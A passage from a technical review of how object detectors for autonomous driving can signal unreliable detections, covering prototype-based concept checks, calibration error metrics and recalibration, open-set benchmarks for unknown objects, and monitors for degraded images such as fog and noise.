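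This partly addresses the objection to displayed prototypes, because the viewer sees what differed as well as what matched. People still have to name the concepts. The contributions come from the network that made the decision, so they are less independent than a check that uses a second model to detect concepts in the image crop.

Dreyer and colleagues got clearly better results with contributions than with activations. They modelled eight similar animal classes at a time and tried to recognise images of other classes from the same family. Across three networks, the AUROC was between 71 and 83 with contributions and between 56 and 61 with average activations. For networks trained on bird species, PCX recognised unrelated photographs with an average AUROC of 98.0, compared with 92.0 for the highest softmax probability and 80.8 for the Mahalanobis distance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10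 and ImageNet, the energy score was slightly better than PCX on average.

A network can routinely rely on features that are poor evidence for a class. The strongest concept in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark that appears on many of the training images. A blurred photograph from an unrelated collection was accepted as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training images of ties are blurred, and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class. A high score therefore indicates that the network used its usual features for the class, and engineers have to inspect the prototypes to find out whether those features are good evidence.

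### PCX on a car detector

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to an object detector, which they say had not been done before. They used YOLOv6 to find cars in drone images of a flood, with 435 images for training and 179 for validation. The detector was weak, with an mAP of 42.5% for cars at an IoU of 0.5.

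They first tested whether the contributions show which channels matter. On 100 validation samples, they removed channels in order of contribution and measured how much the detection's raw score changed, then repeated the test by adding channels back. They did this for every eighth convolutional layer, out of 136. Relevance propagation and two gradient methods worked well, while ranking channels by plain activation was only slightly better than a random order. This supports using contributions in detectors too, although it does not test whether the resulting score can be used to find errors.

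Heydari and colleagues created the prototypes by fitting a mixture of four Gaussians to the car detections in the training images. The four groups correspond to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars. The blurry group contains 11% of the training detections, and its pattern of contributions is almost exactly opposite to the class average, with a cosine of −0.98. They suggest warning the user when a new detection falls into this group.

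The vectors for these groups come from the detector's first convolutional layer, which responds only to local patterns. This is probably why the groups differ mainly by colour. A later layer might have separated the cars by shape or viewing angle.

In the one case they present, the detector had labelled a roof window as a white car, and PCX marked the detection as an outlier because the concept they call "white vehicle side windows" had contributed much more than in the nearest prototype. A dot product like the one in PIEDet would tend to give such a detection a higher score, since the score rises with more evidence in the prototype's direction, whereas a Gaussian lowers the score for too much evidence as well as too little. The concept's name may be misleading. If the concept also comes from the first layer, the channel probably responds to something like a bright patch beside a dark one,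 and the idea of a car window comes from the example images people saw.

Heydari and colleagues do not report how often PCX flags wrong detections or how often it flags correct ones. They could measure both by ranking all the detector's car detections in the validation images by likelihood and counting the errors among the lowest, since the detector makes enough mistakes for this.

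## Turning a score into a probability of being right

A confidence score, a prototype distance and a conformal rank each order detections by reliability. A planner choosing between braking and driving on also needs the probability that a detection is right, because either choice can be a mistake. Engineers estimate this probability by comparing the scores of many annotated detections with whether each detection was right. They judge the estimate by how well calibrated it is.

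### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the detections into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct detections in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |share correct in bin j − mean confidence in bin j|

Here is an example with 100 detections in three bins.

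| Detections | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.09, which most papers write as 9%. This detector is overconfident in every bin. Its mean confidence is 0.78, but only 69 of its 100 detections are correct.

### What changes for boxes

For boxes, the error depends on the IoU threshold at which a detection counts as correct. Suppose 5 of the 45 correct detections in the top bin have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the share of correct detections in that bin to 80% and raises the ECE to 0.14, although the detector has not changed. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) measured an error of 19.2% at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5%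 at 0.75 for a Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO.

Missed objects have no confidence score, so they do not affect calibration. Küppers and colleagues therefore define calibration in terms of precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. A detector that correctly reports one car with 100% confidence but misses nine pedestrians can still be perfectly calibrated.

The ECE also depends on which detections one keeps. In the example, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would leave only the top bin, and the ECE would fall to 0.05. Adding 100 boxes with a confidence of 0 and no object inside would halve the original ECE to 0.045, because these boxes are always wrong, as their score implies. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) tested this with one-pixel dummy boxes in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. The measured error fell as they added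 more boxes, while average precision stayed the same. Real detectors also return many extra boxes. ATSS, for example, returned 86 per image on MS-COCO, where an image contains about seven annotated objects. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that the processing steps after the network, such as removing duplicate boxes, strongly affect calibration.

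Researchers have adapted the ECE to detectors in several ways. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of Küppers and colleagues compares confidence with precision. It can bin detections by box position and size as well as confidence, but most later papers bin by confidence alone. The D-ECE does not measure how well a box fits beyond whether it passes the IoU threshold.

Oksuz and colleagues include how well the boxes fit the objects in their localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE). It compares the mean confidence in each bin with the precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. They compute it for each class separately and average over classes, so that common classes do not dominate. Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.75, 80% of its detections are correct, and the correct ones have a mean IoU of 0.85. The confidence should then be 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the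 detector is overconfident by 0.07 in this bin. By the D-ECE, which compares confidence with precision alone, it is underconfident by 0.05.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) goes further and drops the IoU threshold. Its version, LaECE₀, compares confidence directly with mean IoU and gives false detections an IoU of 0. In the paper's example, the boxes of two detected cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the ideal confidence scores are 1 and 0 for the D-ECE, and 0.74 and 0 for the LaECE. For LaECE₀, they are 0.74 and 0.48.

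They prefer the last pair because it distinguishes a poorly placed box from no object at all. However, a score that follows the expected IoU is no longer a probability of being right. A group of detections with a score of 0.5 could be boxes that each have an IoU of 0.5 with a real car, or perfect boxes mixed with an equal number of boxes on empty road. A planner should treat these groups very differently.

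### Fitting the mapping

Recalibration converts a raw score into a probability without changing the detector. Engineers run the detector on annotated images that it did not train on, mark each detection as correct or wrong, and fit a function that predicts the share of correct detections at each score. The score can be a confidence score, a cosine similarity or a negative squared Mahalanobis distance.

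Logistic calibration, also known as Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

For a confidence score c, the input s is usually its logit, log(c / (1 − c)). In the example with 100 detections, a = 0.9 and b = −0.5 change scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40 to 0.90, 0.62 and 0.30, which reduces the ECE from 0.09 to about 0.01. The ECE would probably be higher on new detections, because a and b were fitted to these 100.

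Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, fixes b at 0. It cannot correct this detector's scores because it applies the same a to every score, and turning 0.95 into 0.90 requires a = 0.75 while turning 0.40 into 0.30 requires a = 2.1. In a test on Cityscapes street scenes, Kuzucu and colleagues found that adding b lowered LaECE₀ from 12.7% to 9.6%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It goes through the detections in order of score, and wherever the share of correct ones drops, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives both their average. If four equally large groups have 30%, 65%, 60% and 90% correct detections, the fitted probabilities are 0.30, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.90. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more data than fitting two parameters does, and it gives many detections the same probability.

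A prototype distance should work as an input to either method. But all the recalibration experiments described here use confidence scores, so they do not show how accurate the probabilities would be for distances. The mapping also requires annotations, which PLUM's ranks do not. A class distance hardly changes with box placement, so the probability would average over well and badly placed boxes at the same distance.

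The images used for the fit have to resemble those the detector will run on. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to recalibrate a Deformable DETR trained on MS-COCO, which had a D-ECE of 12.8% before recalibration. Fitting on held-out MS-COCO images lowered the D-ECE to 1.3%, but fitting on images from another collection, Objects365, raised it to 14.2%.

### Box size and position

A single mapping for all boxes can be right on average and still be wrong for each kind of box. Suppose a detector gives a confidence of 0.6 to 100 large boxes, of which 80 are correct, and to 100 small boxes, of which 40 are correct. Overall, 60% are correct, so the ECE is 0 and a mapping based on confidence alone would leave the scores unchanged. Yet the detector is underconfident by 0.2 on large boxes and overconfident by 0.2 on small ones.

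Küppers and colleagues found such differences in real detectors, with the error growing towards the image border. They therefore give the mapping the box's centre coordinates, width and height along with the confidence. The simplest version is a logistic fit with one weight per input, which takes six parameters. Because it has only one weight for horizontal position, it can lower the probability towards one side of the image but not both. A larger version with 61 parameters includes squares and products of the inputs, so it can lower the probability at both edges.

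The table shows D-ECE in percent on MS-COCO, with detections binned by confidence and either size or position. SSD is a detector that doesn't use proposals. "With box information" means the version with squares and products, given only the size or only the position.

| Detector and bins | Uncalibrated | Confidence only | With box information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, size | 18.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
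| Faster R-CNN, position | 18.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| SSD, size | 11.4 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| SSD, position | 8.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Box size clearly matters for SSD, where a mapping based on confidence alone removes almost none of the error. Adding position barely improves these logistic fits, even though errors are larger near the border. Position helps slightly more in a fit that looks up the share of correct detections in each bin, reducing the error for Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 4.6%.

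Part of the remaining error is probably noise. These measurements divide the detections into up to 512 bins. If a bin holds 50 detections and 70% of them should be correct, the actual share will differ from 70% by about 5 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

Differences in calibration between box sizes also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, no confidence threshold can separate the large boxes from the small ones. If the detector gave large boxes 0.8 and small ones 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would keep only the large ones and raise precision from 60% to 80%. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected average precision is highest when detections are sorted by their true probability of being correct.

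Their first attempt to benefit from this failed. They split the detections of each class into three size groups and replaced each confidence with the share of correct detections in its bin. The CenterNet detector's mAP fell from 40.1 to 35.7, because all detections in a bin received the same value and could no longer be ranked against each other. Interpolating between bins and giving each bin the same number of detections, along with two smaller changes, raised it to 40.4. Isotonic regression within size groups lowered mAP by 0.9 points, again because of ties. Across the detectors they tested, removing the size bias raised mAP by at most 0.6 points. The stronger reason to include box size is therefore that it makes the probability correct for small and large boxes separately. PLUM ranks boxes within size groups for much the same reason.

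### Why a rank of 0.03 is not a 3% chance

A conformal rank limits false alarms on known objects, but it does not give the chance that a flagged detection covers a known object, because that also depends on how common unknown objects are.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 detections cover unknown objects, and a test flags 5% of the known and 60% of the unknown ones.

| | Known objects | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
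| All detections | 9,900 | 100 |
| Flagged | 495 | 60 |
| Passed | 9,405 | 40 |

Only 60 of the 555 flagged detections, about 11%, are unknown objects. A flag is still useful evidence, because it multiplies the odds that an object is unknown by 0.60/0.05 = 12, from 1:99 to about 1:8. The 11% would rise to 57% if 10% of all detections were unknown objects, and fall to 1.2% if only 0.1% were.

The same reasoning applies to a single rank. About 1% of known detections have a rank between 0.025 and 0.035, because the ranks of known objects are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 10% of unknown detections also fall in this range, then among 9,900 known and 100 unknown detections, it contains 99 known and 10 unknown ones. A detection with a rank of 0.03 therefore has a 91% chance of covering a known object. Its probability of being right is lower, because known objects can be mislabelled, such as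 a cyclist labelled "pedestrian".

Recalibration accounts for the base rate of correct detections only in the images used for the fit. The logit of the fitted probability is the sum of two terms: one that reflects how much more often the score occurs among correct detections than among wrong ones, and the logarithm of the overall odds of being correct. Küppers and colleagues omit the overall odds from their derivation for simplicity, but the fitted constant b can absorb them. If false detections become more common on the road and the overall odds halve, a detection with a fitted probability of 0.9 has odds of 4.5 instead of 9, so its true probability is 0.82.

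### Disputes over measurement

Some researchers try to improve calibration during training by adding a term to the loss. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) proposes one such term, BPC, and reports lower calibration errors than strong baselines on six datasets. Cal-DETR is a Deformable DETR trained for better calibration.

Kuzucu and colleagues object that the usual comparisons favour these methods. Many papers compute the D-ECE on detections with a confidence above 0.30 but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, so the two metrics cover different sets of detections. With Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE only at the threshold of 0.30, and plain temperature scaling beat it at all other thresholds. Papers also often fit the competing recalibration on a different image collection, which puts it at a disadvantage.

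The next table shows their own comparison on MS-COCO, in percent, for detections above 0.30.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated Deformable DETR | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 13.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Logistic fit for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic fit for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic fit for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Simple recalibration performs far better than the alternatives, but only on the measure it was fitted for. A logistic fit for precision nearly eliminates the D-ECE but makes the LaECE worse. An engineer therefore has to decide what the score should mean before fitting the recalibration.

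Undertrained detectors can also distort comparisons. In earlier results on Cityscapes, Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 8.4% and the ordinary detector 13.8%. After Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors for longer and on larger images, Cal-DETR reached 4.0% and the ordinary detector 2.9%.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts this criticism but defends training-time calibration for tiny objects, such as people in infrared images from drones. If a box is 10 pixels wide, a 4-pixel shift lowers its IoU to 0.43, so the box counts as wrong. The same shift leaves a 100-pixel box with an IoU of 0.92. Recalibration after training can only rescale the scores, while a better definition of "correct" can improve the training. The paper considers IoU stable enough for cameras on vehicles, so this exception matters less there, though it may matter for very distant pedestrians.

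To choose which detections to keep, Kuzucu and colleagues use an accuracy measure called the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = (false detections + missed objects + sum of placement errors) / (false detections + missed objects + correct detections)

Each correct detection has a placement error between 0 and 1. With six correct detections that each have a placement error of 0.2, two false detections and two missed objects, the LRP is (2 + 2 + 1.2)/10 = 0.52. A low confidence threshold adds false detections and a high one adds missed objects, so the LRP is lowest somewhere in between. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold was around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so a common threshold of 0.30 puts Faster R-CNN at a disadvantage.

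Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024, revised December 2025) argue in *Quantifying the Reliability of Predictions in Detection Transformers* that common metrics fail to identify which predictions to trust. Detection transformers return a fixed number of predictions, often several hundred per image. During training, an algorithm matches each annotated object to a single prediction. The matched prediction usually has a well-calibrated score, while others on the same object often have accurate boxes but scores that are far too low. For Cal-DETR, average precision is best at a confidence threshold of 0, which keeps all the extra predictions. Calibration errors are often lowest at a threshold near 1, because the few remaining boxes are almost certainly correct and the error measures don't penalize missed objects.

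Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error, which they compute for each annotated object instead of each detection. They average the class probabilities of all kept predictions that overlap the object sufficiently and compute

error = Σ_c (t_c − p̄_c)²

where t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p̄_c is the average probability of class c. Suppose only the probability for "pedestrian" is above zero. A pedestrian with one prediction at 0.8 then has an error of 0.04. Keeping a second prediction at 0.2 lowers the average to 0.5 and raises the error to 0.25. With no prediction at all, the error is 1. The threshold with the lowest error is about 0.3 for Cal-DETR and 0.5 for another model, UP-DETR.

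They then tested whether each metric ranks four models in the same order as calibration errors on the matched predictions do. The average correlation was 0.95 for their metric and −0.85 for LaECE₀ at the threshold with the lowest LRP, the combination that Kuzucu and colleagues recommend. But the ordinary D-ECE at the much-criticised fixed threshold of 0.3 reached 0.93, and four models are too few to establish a ranking of metrics. The new error also leaves out false detections that overlap no annotated object, such as a pedestrian detected on an empty road. The metric can help to choose a threshold, but it cannot confirm that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct.

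Oksuz and colleagues propose testing calibration as part of a larger task, self-aware object detection. The detector first accepts or rejects the whole image, then reports calibrated detections for accepted images, and must keep working when image quality declines. They reject whole images rather than single detections because unlabelled objects in the training data make it unclear which detections count as unknown. Their overall grade is a harmonic mean, so one weak component lowers it sharply. The best detector for driving scenes scored 44.7 out of 100. Calibration was the easier component to improve, as fitting a straight line for each class lowered the LaECE of Faster R-CNN from 26.5% to 9.8% on driving scenes.

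### Calibration in changed weather

The newest measurements are from November 2026, in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* by Mahin, Das and colleagues. They trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the ECE in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

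| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors, which have low calibration errors, give the most reliable confidence scores. But at night, the mAP of YOLO11m fell from 68.2 to 31.7, yet its calibration error improved. Large numbers of boxes with confidence close to 0 could produce this pattern, as the dummy boxes did for Oksuz and colleagues. Mahin and colleagues state neither a confidence threshold nor the number of bins, so it is hard to tell how well calibrated the boxes sent to a planner would be.

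The high values for DETR are also weak evidence against transformers. Its mAP was only 28.0 even in clear weather, which suggests poor training, and the Cityscapes results show how much calibration error can fall with better training. Faster R-CNN shows the clearest sign of a problem, since its error rises by 3 to 8 points outside clear weather. Some of this rise may come from ACDC's different locations and cameras, because the test includes no clear-weather images from ACDC.

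Recalibration on clear images can help in bad weather, but not in every new setting. On Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to clear images and lowered LaECE₀ from 20.3% to 9.0%. The same fit lowered it from 18.5% to 10.0% on a version with artificial fog, and from 21.4% to 16.4% on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. But a fit on MS-COCO slightly raised the error on everyday photographs from a different collection, from 16.4% to 17.2%. To check whether a fit still works in snow or with a new camera, an engineer has to annotate some detections from those conditions, and can then use them for a new fit.

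## Objects and conditions absent from the training data

Recalibrated probabilities and conformal ranks both rely on images that resemble what the camera will see on the road. They can fail when the vehicle meets a new kind of object, such as a camel, or a known object under new conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog, at night, in a blurred image or through another camera. A planner should treat these two cases differently. It cannot predict the camel's movements from its label, which is wrong. The pedestrian's label may well be right, but fog makes it more likely that the detector has missed someone else nearby.

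### One distance, two causes

A prototype check reduces the difference between a feature and a class mean to one number, discarding its direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the pedestrian mean is (10, 0), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the threshold is a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99, which passes 95% of pedestrians. Suppose fog moves a pedestrian's feature to (9, 1.2), and a deer that the detector labels "pedestrian" has a feature at (11, −1.2). Both features have a squared distance of 1/4 + 1.44/0.25 = 6.01, so the check flags both.

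Fog changes an object's features because it weakens the contrast and texture that the network's layers respond to. If the features of a pedestrian shift in a direction in which pedestrian features vary little in clear weather, the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the shift, and the check can flag a correct detection as unreliable.

Lee and colleagues derive a bound on false alarms that holds even when the reference detections and the new detections come from different conditions. For every alarm level α up to 10%, the false-alarm rate within a group of boxes is at most α + δ. Here δ is the largest amount, across all possible thresholds, by which the share of new known detections scoring below the threshold exceeds the share of references scoring below it. Suppose 5% of the clear-weather references score below a threshold, but 25% of the known objects in fog do. A check meant to flag 5% of known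 objects then flags 25%, and δ is at least 20 percentage points. On validation images recorded under the same conditions as the references, PLUM's largest δ was 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues did not measure δ in fog or snow, but an engineer could, using detections of known objects in those conditions.

The other boxes in the image can help distinguish unknown objects from unfamiliar conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens. If flags were independent, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag four or more of ten known objects in about 0.1% of images. If fog raised the rate to 25%, this would happen in 22% of images. Several flags in one image therefore suggest fog or a dirty lens more than several unknown objects. This evidence is weaker in practice because detections in one image depend on each other, and unknown objects can appear together, as in a herd of deer.

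### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

Any check based on resemblance has more trouble identifying near unknowns, which look like a known class, than far unknowns, which don't. In classifier tests by Yahiaoui and colleagues, every score did worse on near unknowns than on far ones.

PLUM's published failure case is a zebra that Faster R-CNN labels "horse". The zebra's feature is close enough to a class mean that PLUM accepts the detection at an alarm level of 5%. In other images, PLUM flags large boxes on zebras, which a single threshold for all boxes accepts. The result therefore depends on more than the species, and may also depend on the animal's pose or which part of its body is visible. Lee and colleagues picked these images as illustrations, so the images do not show how often PLUM accepts a zebra.

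When a detector has no class for an object and gives it the wrong label, the harm depends on how the planner uses that label. Labelling a zebra "horse" does little harm if the vehicle would brake the same way for both. But if the detector labels an e-scooter rider "pedestrian", the planner may predict walking speed for someone travelling at 20 kilometres per hour.

### The standard benchmark and its "unknown" images

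Most published figures for unknown objects, including PLUM's, come from a benchmark that Du and colleagues released with VOS in 2022. The detector trains on PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K, then runs on test images from the same collection and on images from MS-COCO or OpenImages that are supposed to contain no known class. For PASCAL-VOC, Isaac-Medina and Breckon removed every MS-COCO test image that contained any of the 20 known classes, which left 930 images. Each detection counts as known or unknown according to the image it came from, without comparing individual boxes with annotations.

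This rule fails if known objects remain in the "unknown" images. *FindMeIfYouCan* reports people and parts of people in these images, only some of them annotated. Some of the images also show dining tables, a known class in PASCAL-VOC, but the annotators marked only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

Known objects make up 13% of all detections on the unknown images, according to He and colleagues. Suppose this share is the same in every pairing, and a perfect score treats these objects like any other known objects. It would rank all comparisons with the truly unknown 87% correctly, and half of the comparisons with the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.87 × 100 + 0.13 × 50 = 93.5, yet PLUM reaches 94.5 or more in three of the four pairings. The share may be smaller in those pairings, or the leftover known objects may look unusual, such as a hand beside a plate. PLUM may also respond to something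 other than the objects.

The benchmark also leaves out unknown objects that the detector misses. The table gives the percentage of unknown images for which *FindMeIfYouCan* reports no detections above the confidence threshold.

| Detector | VOC / OpenImages | VOC / COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages | BDD100K / COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.4 | 35.8 | 59.2 | 45.3 |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 24.1 | 32.6 | 53.7 | 40.4 |

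For BDD100K with OpenImages, the published AUROC and FPR95 are computed from about 40% of the unknown images. In one example, the detector misses camels and wrongly reports a car, and only the car detection affects these metrics.

*FindMeIfYouCan* repaired the benchmark by removing images with known classes, first automatically and then by hand. It divided the unknown images for PASCAL-VOC into near and far sets and added more images to both. The near set includes foxes, leopards, zebras, laptops and beds, which resemble known classes such as dogs, cats, horses, televisions and sofas. The unknown images for BDD100K form a third set, called "farther" because they are less similar to the known images, as measured with CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors for comparison. The three sets contain 7,767 images in total.

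The new benchmark also compares detections with the annotated unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the system finds and marks as unknown, and the normalised open-set error is the share that it reports as a known class. Averaged over several detectors, unknown recall was about 14% on the near set, compared with about 9% on the farther set for scores computed from features and 3% for scores computed from the detector's outputs. The open-set error was also highest on the near set, while AUROC and FPR95 showed no consistent difference between the sets.

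Near unknowns, which are unknown objects that resemble known classes, are easier to find but also easier to mistake for known objects. A likely reason is that a detector learns to draw boxes around things that look like its known classes. A camel may get a box because it has legs and a body, while an object unlike any known class often gets none. A score for single boxes cannot flag an object that has no box. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 20 of 100 unknown objects, and the check flags 18 of those boxes, or 90%. The planner still gets no warning about 82 objects, because 80 have no box and the check missed 2.

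The low recall also depends on the confidence threshold, because a lower threshold would produce more boxes to check. The annotations are also incomplete, so the open-set measures cannot correctly count detected unknown objects that nobody annotated. *FindMeIfYouCan* recommends using these measures together with AUROC and FPR95. Its feature scores mostly use layers near the detector's output, so the results do not show how PLUM would perform on the new sets.

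### Boxes without objects

In the VOS benchmark, known and unknown images come from different collections, with different cameras and scenes. A score can therefore do well by measuring differences between the collections rather than between the objects, especially with BDD100K's driving images.

Lee and colleagues test for this by pairing each detection with a background box, which is the same size and placed at random in a part of the same image that no detection covers. They then compute the AUROC between background boxes from known and unknown images. If a score depends only on the object in a box, this AUROC should be 50. PLUM's is 73.5 for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages and within 6 points of 50 for the other three pairings.

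In a second test, Lee and colleagues replace the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, so that the known and unknown objects come from the same dataset. The table shows how far each score's background AUROC is from 50 and, in the last column, how much its AUROC for objects changes in the second test. A good score has values near 0 in every column.

| Score | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages | Change with same source |
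|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
| Energy | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | −1.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance on fc2 | 4.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 26.7 | +3.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | −2.0 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 | −28.4 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.1 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | −0.6 |

SAFE's scores for background boxes almost completely separate BDD100K from the photo collections. In the second test, SAFE's AUROC falls by 28.4 points, from roughly 79 to close to chance.

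PLUM's 73.5 is harder to interpret. A box that overlaps no detection can still contain an unknown object that the detector missed, and the unknown images contain many such objects. A low score would be correct for these boxes, so part of the deviation from 50 may be legitimate. The second test covers only MS-COCO, so it supports PLUM's AUROC of 91.5 with that collection but not the higher value of 94.5 with OpenImages.

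Part of VOS's lead may come from the choice of images. Lee and colleagues cite *Incremental Object-based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, in which Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025) found that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when known and unknown objects both come from MS-COCO. The effect is much smaller in Lee and colleagues' own test, where the AUROC of VOS hardly changes and that of plain confidence rises by 2.1 points. That rise would narrow VOS's lead of 6.4 points without closing it. The size of the effect probably depends on how the test is set up.

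Published scores on this benchmark therefore reflect both the novelty of the objects and differences between photo collections. A lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method would recognise more unknown objects on the road. SAFE's lower FPR95 for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages is especially weak evidence, because its background AUROC in this pairing is 39 points from 50. Before choosing a score, an engineer should run the background test and compare known and unknown objects recorded by the same camera.

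### Noise, fog and other changed conditions

Sensitivity to the whole image is useful if the aim is to notice changed conditions. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) train a monitor for this purpose that gives each image one score and does not score individual boxes. They attach a small network to several backbone layers and run it alongside the normal detector, so the detections stay the same.

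To train the monitor, Becker and colleagues degrade clean images with random sequences of operations such as blur, noise and compression. Two different images with the same sequence form a matching pair. The loss pulls their embeddings together and pushes the embeddings of differently degraded images apart. This trains the network to ignore what an image shows, so a dog and a street with the same blur should end up close together. They also shrink some degraded images, enlarge them again and treat the results as non-matching, so the network has to detect small losses of detail.

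The only prototype is μ, a running average of the embeddings of clean images. The score of a new image with embedding z is

S = 1 − z · μ

Both vectors have length 1, so S is 0 when they point in the same direction. An image with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the prototype scores 0.6. Engineers use clean validation images to set the alarm threshold, based on how many false alarms they accept.

In the main test, Becker and colleagues corrupt MS-COCO images at five levels of severity. The next table gives the AUROC, which here is the percentage chance that a corrupted image gets a higher alarm score than a clean one. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use features from a YOLOv10 detector. The confidence score is the best of those they tried.

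| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Degradation monitor | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

The ordinary feature distances rise when only the image quality changes, so a large distance does not necessarily mean a new object. However, they miss many mild corruptions, which barely change the detector's confidence. The comparison favours the degradation monitor, because it trains on degraded images while the feature distances use only clean ones. The test corruptions differ from those in training, but both include types such as blur and noise.

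Real weather is harder to recognise. Becker and colleagues compared clear images with images of heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog from three driving collections. Each comparison used clear and bad-weather images from the same collection, which avoids the main weakness of the VOS benchmark. The AUROC ranged from 64 to 91, and adding artificial weather to the training images raised it to between 72 and 97.

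The monitor may need a new threshold for a new camera. After training on MS-COCO, it reached an AUROC of 94.2 for the mildest corruptions on KITTI, a collection of driving images, without further training. This AUROC measures only how well the scores separate clean KITTI images from corrupted ones. If the new camera raised all scores by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set on MS-COCO could flag clean KITTI images.

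Becker and colleagues stress that their score does not predict whether detections are correct, because the detector still works on some degraded images and fails on some clean ones. The score could still help select suitable references for a prototype check. A pedestrian in fog would then be compared only with known objects in similarly degraded images, much as PLUM compares small boxes only with small boxes. With three levels of degradation, PLUM's eight groups would become 24, and each would need enough reference detections. Neither Becker and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues test this combination.

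*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, examines how closely feature distance follows detection quality. Chen and Wang trained a small YOLOv5 detector on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They computed one Euclidean distance per image from the detector's features, and then added more than 20 levels of two types of noise, one grainy and one blocky. As the distance grew, the overlap between detected and annotated objects fell. This relationship differed between simulated towns, so the same distance can correspond to different levels of detection quality.

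Clean images from Town10 had distances of about 180 to 200, and those from other towns about 220 to 260. Photographs from MS-COCO, which Chen and Wang call irrelevant, lay mostly between 260 and 280. Chen and Wang suggest an alarm threshold of about 240, which would also reject many clean images from the other towns. The MS-COCO photographs include cars and people, which the detector was trained to detect, so their large distances may partly reflect the difference between simulated and real images.

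The thesis tests the threshold on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245 by removing those that the check flagged. This raised the mean IoU by about 25%, from 0.0284 to 0.0354, but both values are close to zero, so the detector had already almost completely failed on these images. To be useful, the check would have to flag images at a shorter distance. The thesis tests only artificial noise, not fog, darkness or real cameras.

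### Animals, debris and unusual vehicles

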